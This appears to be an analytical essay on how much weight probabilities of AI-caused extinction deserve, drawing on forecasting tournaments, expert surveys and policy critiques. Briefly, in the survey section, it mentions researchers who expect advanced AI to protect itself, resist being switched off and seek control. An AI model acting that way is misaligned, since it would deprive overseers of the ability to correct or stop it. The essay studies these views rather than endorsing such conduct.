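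In a weaker argument in the same essay, Cosmos Institute asks what outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong, since survival fits the other 70% and doom fits the 30%. But no single outcome could refute a 30% chance of rain tomorrow either. Extinction forecasts differ from rain forecasts because people can score them only if the extinction didn't happen, so the lowest probability will always score best. Someone who had forecast 0% every year for the past century would have a perfect record.

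Cosmos Institute would rather researchers make intermediate claims that could prove false, such as a prediction that a certain kind of training will make a model deceptive. People can build up records on questions like that. But the essay says nobody has a tested model for turning such findings into a probability of extinction. During the COVID pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists could feed hospitalization rates into their models and compare the results with actual deaths.

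### Hájek's argument

Cosmos Institute also relies on Alan Hájek, who argued that "the reference class problem is your problem too". He meant that every interpretation of probability runs into the problem of choosing a reference class when applied to a single event, though people usually associate it with frequentists, who need a set of cases to count. Someone who thinks probabilities are physical tendencies has to say which features of the situation produce the tendency. A subjectivist who wants credences to follow known frequencies has to say which frequencies. A more permissive subjectivist can avoid the choice by allowing any coherent credence, but then has no advice for someone who wants to know what to believe.

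For AI, the candidate reference classes in Cosmos Institute's essay include "new technology going wrong" and "species-level catastrophe", which suggest different probabilities. The probability of impeachment also depends on the reference class. Before Biden, 44 people had been president and the House had impeached three of them, which gives a base rate of 7%. But each of the last four had faced a House with an opposition majority at some point, and it impeached two of them, which gives 50%. Samotsvety's 17% is between the two, and no rule determines exactly where between them a forecast should be.

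So if Hájek's argument counts against any one-off probability, it counts against all of them. Anyone who rejects p(doom) because of it should also reject the 17%, and probably the chance of rain tomorrow, because tomorrow belongs to both the class of December days and the class of days after a storm. But Samotsvety gets feedback on its choice of reference classes, and a forecaster of extinction doesn't. A team that keeps picking bad reference classes for political questions will get bad scores and can learn to pick better ones.

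The same problem comes up when people use a forecaster's record as evidence. A superforecaster's p(doom) belongs both to the class of all that person's forecasts, where the record is excellent, and to the class of forecasts about AI, where the record might be worse.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best test so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. From June to October they made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, argued over them in teams, and could earn money both for accuracy and for persuading others. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. (Extinction here included any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors.)

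According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds. So the convergence Alexander describes did not happen for p(doom), at least between these two groups, whose medians differed by a factor of eight after months of argument. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

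Answers about extinction can also depend on the question's format. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee replying to questions under the institute's announcement thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who knew more about the subject or about probability, but they hadn't been tested for it.

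By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

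| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these four results were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen. But language models improved faster than expected, which raised all the scores, so it is fairer to count the results as one large miss than as four. The forecasters did not underrate technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and at least 30 times as much carbon to be captured from the air.

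None of this shows that 0.38% was too low. For AI to kill everyone, it would have to be dangerous as well as capable, and people's defenses would have to fail. A mathematics medal is little evidence of either. But the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI, which undercuts one reason for preferring their number, that they are better at forecasting in general. The experts' better record on AI doesn't vindicate their 3% either. Across the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-run risks. This was a weak test, with only 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving trends. It could have missed a modest relationship, but it gives no grounds for choosing between the two groups.

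### Results since 2025

Later forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record, and most of the misses underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were about right for two benchmarks and fairly close for two more, but 20 percentage points too low for a test of hacking skills. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median superforecaster said 3.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model from Anthropic had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

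That summer, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, during 2026, and AI did solve one. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work well elsewhere seem to break down. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares various groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

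Forecasters have responded to the evidence, as Alexander's argument requires. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. But people who revise upward year after year have probably been reacting too slowly, since a forecaster who can foresee raising an estimate should raise it immediately.

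AI systems have made the argument from track records harder to apply to p(doom). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. If a good record on ordinary questions were enough, the models' numbers for AI risk would count as "chances" as much as any human's. In the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median probability that four leading models gave for a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Human experts who had answered a similar question a few months earlier gave 2% and 5%. The models also disagreed with one another, with answers for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

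The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

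## How much weight p(doom) figures deserve in argument and policy

A p(doom) can't be checked against a track record, so its weight has to come from the reasoning behind it. Critics on social media had complained that people use probabilities "as a substitute for reasoning". Alexander replies in the Astral Codex Ten essay that a probability is the output of reasoning. One person may reach 1% after spending hundreds of hours on models and arguments, while another just says "I don't know, seems unlikely, maybe 1%". The second person's reasoning is weak, but adding a number doesn't make it weaker, and nobody calls "seems unlikely" a substitute for thought. Formal models still require judgment, because several models usually fit a problem and somebody has to decide how far to trust each.

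Steven Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) revived the complaint in November 2026, criticizing Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction through AI, which by then ranged from one in five to one in three. Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, gave Pinker a point for calling such figures "moods with decimal points".

### Citing an expert's number

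Alexander writes that some people get angry when they have a whole argument for a low risk and somebody answers that Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 20%. He compares the answer to "Climatologists believe global warming is real", which refers to climatologists' arguments without being an argument itself. It should count for something that those arguments convinced people who know the subject. Anyone who wants Bengio's arguments can read his papers.

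The two statements are of the same kind, but they don't deserve the same weight, because climatologists agree about warming while AI researchers are divided about doom. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the risk at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, puts it near zero. A listener who moves toward 20% on hearing about Bengio should move back on hearing about LeCun. A survey is a better parallel with the climatologists because it gives evidence about the whole profession. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

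For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a five-point scale. Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first regard AI as a tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second expect advanced AI to act as an agent that protects itself and seeks control. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

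The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, the skeptics' low estimates would deserve less weight.

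But people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the fear may come first. The correlations were also weak (−0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated), and only about ten respondents worked in AI safety. Field's survey also included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One text summarized the worries of Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, about controlling AI. The ratings hardly changed. With 87 people split among four texts, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it doesn't support the idea that skeptics would change their minds once they read the arguments.

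Bengio's 20% is therefore useful mainly to people who haven't studied the matter. Someone with a detailed argument for a lower figure can take it as a sign that there may be something worth reading, and can reasonably ask which premise of their argument Bengio would reject.

One way to handle experts' disagreement is to average their numbers, which Alexander thinks is justified because the wisdom of crowds works very well. It works when people's errors are independent. Suppose two people guess the number of beans in a jar. The first writes 1,000. The second would have said 5,000, but sees the first guess and sensibly writes 3,000. The average of the written guesses is 2,000. It would have been 3,000 if the second person hadn't seen the first guess, which now has three times the weight of the second person's own judgment. AI researchers publish their p(doom)s and read one another's, so an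 average of them may count some judgments several times.

### Objections from people who fear AI

Some of the sharpest critics of p(doom) accept assigning probabilities to one-off events and think AI may well kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first to warn of the danger, spent two decades telling people to stop exchanging made-up "AI timelines" at parties, then saw them exchange p(doom)s instead. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his objections.

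He wants probabilities of doom that are conditional on what people do. A single unconditional figure doesn't show how much the risk depends on human choices. He also points out that people with the same number may have wildly different models. Suppose two people both say 5%. One thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but expects governments to stop it in time. The other expects nobody to stop it and thinks it will be harmless. Only the first has reason to want a treaty. If governments took that person's 5% as a reason to relax, they would remove the caution that made it so low.

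Yudkowsky also doubts that most people have the training to produce a meaningful number, and thinks that turning rough intuitions into one may distort a person's own thinking. He says the figure works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, declines to give interviewers a p(doom) because he isn't very confident in his answer and thinks the habit of asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses look more important than they are.

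Instead of asking for someone's p(doom), Yudkowsky would ask what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. People who replied to the post asked whose policy he meant and how certain the prevention had to be. A policy that leaves a 1% risk is very different from one that leaves 50%. Answering his question therefore still involves probabilities, but they are attached to policies, as he wanted. One person who replied defended "What's your P(AI takeover)" as a perfectly reasonable question, and habitually estimates the risk under different assumptions, such as a responsible company having a three-year lead.

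The word "doom" is also ambiguous. Someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand people for study may report a p(doom) of about zero, which a listener will take for optimism. Stating the event and the deadline solves this but makes the question longer.

Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, detests the p(doom) meme for a different reason. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he recommends discussing ideas and not worrying about whether someone has arrived at the right probability. Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows what a listener can miss by asking only for the final number. The odds after new evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take a born pessimist who starts at 99:1 in favor of extinction, for no good reason. This person then learns of a promising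 safety technique, and judges the news 11 times as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't:

99/1 × 1/11 = 9/1.

A pessimist who starts out 99% sure of doom and then sees only reassuring evidence might still report a p(doom) of 90%. Listeners hear this as bad news, but a listener who started at even odds and accepted the same evidence would drop to 1:11, or about 8%. The 90% comes mostly from the pessimist's temperament, which nobody else has a reason to adopt.

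Some people publish both their total estimate and the reasons it changed. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2026) explains a rise from 3.38% in just over a year. The odds grew about sixfold, and what Robins learned in that year is more useful to a reader than the estimate's second decimal place. But the total still matters to anyone who has to act, because good news that lowers the pessimist's estimate is no reason to oppose a treaty if the remaining risk really is 90%.

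Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on Doom Debates for a p(doom), grants part of the criticism. If everyone's answer fell between 10% and 90%, he would agree that arguing over 30% or 70% was a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests dispute the idea of such a probability or give something like 0.1%. He thinks the answer may carry only one bit of information, but an important one. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark said above 90% and Ball below 0.1%, and Shapira found that this difference explained most of their disagreement about policy.

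Different definitions can't explain a gap that wide, so Shapira's question does separate people with different views. But their answers don't show whether Ball opposes strict rules because he thinks the risk is tiny, or whether some people settle on a tiny risk because they oppose strict rules. Even a correct answer wouldn't show what to prepare for. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026) recalls planners at a maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their total might have been exactly right, and they still would not have known from it that customers would want laptops and game consoles. A government that knew the exact p(doom) would likewise not know whether to guard its laboratories against engineered viruses or its power grid against hackers.

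### Are the estimates good enough for governments?

The most thorough case against using these numbers in policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They object to governments relying on forecasts of AI extinction, but not to forecasts made as an academic exercise or to help private companies. They "largely agree" with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving unique events probabilities.

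Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a skeptic. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do. For AI extinction, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is to deduce the probability from a theory. For asteroids, astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. The third is to ask for trust based on a good forecasting record, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can have a relevant one.

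This matters more for a state than for someone offering odds on the Kentucky Derby, because a government has to justify its restrictions to the people it restricts. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that it should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would certainly burden many people and companies because of a speculative danger. They also doubt that officials can use the numbers properly. Lina Khan, then the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the term for people whose figure is at most about a thousandth of that.

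The principle is reasonable for expensive rules but hard to apply to new dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. A state that waited until no reasonable person could object would rarely act early.

### Detecting exaggerated tail risks

Narayanan and Kapoor support their argument about track records with a calculation about *tail risks*, outcomes such as extinction that have a very low probability and very large consequences. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. They find that F needs about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score. With the *logarithmic score*, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the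 probability given to what happened, F needs about a hundred million. They conclude that systematic exaggeration of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

Those enormous numbers depend on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. Luck in the draw of events then outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, and that luck cancels out.

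Consider only events below 1%, and write ε for G's floor of 0.01. On an event with true probability p, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3 over the range from 0 to ε. The gap between their scores on a single event has a variance of about ε³/3. For F to be ahead with 95% probability after n events, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations:

n × ε²/3 = 1.645 × √(n × ε³/3), so n ≈ 8/ε ≈ 800.

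Since only one event in a hundred falls below 1%, a mixed list has to contain about 80,000. The logarithmic score gives similar results.

| Forecasts needed for a 95% chance that F scores better | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| The same events, of every probability | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same events, all below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

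A rough check gives the same result. Of 1,000 events with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about 5 will happen, whereas G's forecasts imply 10, a difference large enough to notice. A larger exaggeration would be noticeable even sooner. If someone assigns 1% to each of 300 independent events whose real probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, whereas at 1% each there would be a 95% chance of at least one.

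So tournaments could catch people who exaggerate the odds of rare events, but only by asking hundreds of questions about such events. That can't be done for extinction, because there is only one event to forecast, and every year of survival so far fits a risk of one in a million about as well as a risk of 1%. Questions about dam failures, coups and other rare events would expose a forecaster who puts 1% on anything strange, but someone who is accurate about dams may still be wrong about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody can check a p(doom) against outcomes, though not because of their calculation.

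They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, though in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the superforecasters gave far lower estimates than the AI experts. Their argument about scoring is weaker. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens, so they think uncertain forecasters will report the high end of their range. But a forecaster torn equally between 0.01% and 10% has a credence of about 5%, the average of the two, and gets the best expected score by reporting it, so the scoring rule doesn't inflate the estimate.

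### Acting without a reliable number

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities help people reason even about events without a clear reference class. She imagines one person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack only a 1% chance, so they raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The second had thought it 80% likely, so they raise theirs only to 10.2%.

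The first person's numbers in Hickman's example are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the total, which is ten times the stated one in a million. The error strengthens her case more than she intended, because someone who had only called the risk "negligible" would never have found it.

Hickman also values seeing how a crowd's forecast changes. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their forecast rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. A policymaker would have done well to watch that forecast, but users could follow troop movements week by week, and they learned the outcome within months. For AI, her approach works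 best on the warning signs that might come before a catastrophe, which she considers more useful to policymakers than the details of p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor are also open to forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, as long as the questions are unambiguous.

The two sides differ more over what to do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected beneath their essay that the uncertainty applies to low estimates as well as high ones. If nobody can tell a risk of 1% from one in a million, nobody can rule out 10% either. The claim that restrictions would make things worse is also a forecast about extinction, with no reference class or track record to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom.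 This principle is not evidence that the risk is low, though it may be a good reason not to pass a costly law.

They prefer policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked that the same policies also do good if it is high. How much the uncertainty matters then depends on what a policy costs. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of an institute that brings mathematicians into AI safety because, if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This calculation requires an estimate of how much an action changes the risk, rather than a p(doom), but the 0.1% is as hard to support as any p(doom).

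Suppose instead that a measure would remove a tenth of whatever risk there is, and count only the eight billion people now alive. (Narayanan and Kapoor warn that counting everyone who might ever be born leads to a version of Pascal's wager, in which preventing extinction takes priority over everything else, however unlikely extinction is.) In expectation, the measure saves 24 million lives at the tournament experts' 3%, 3 million at the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 800 at one in a million. Better testing of new models would be worth its price at either of the first two figures, so experts and superforecasters could both support it without agreeing on the risk. A long halt to AI development would also delay any medicines AI might help discover, so the difference between saving 3 million lives and saving 800 could decide whether a halt is justified.
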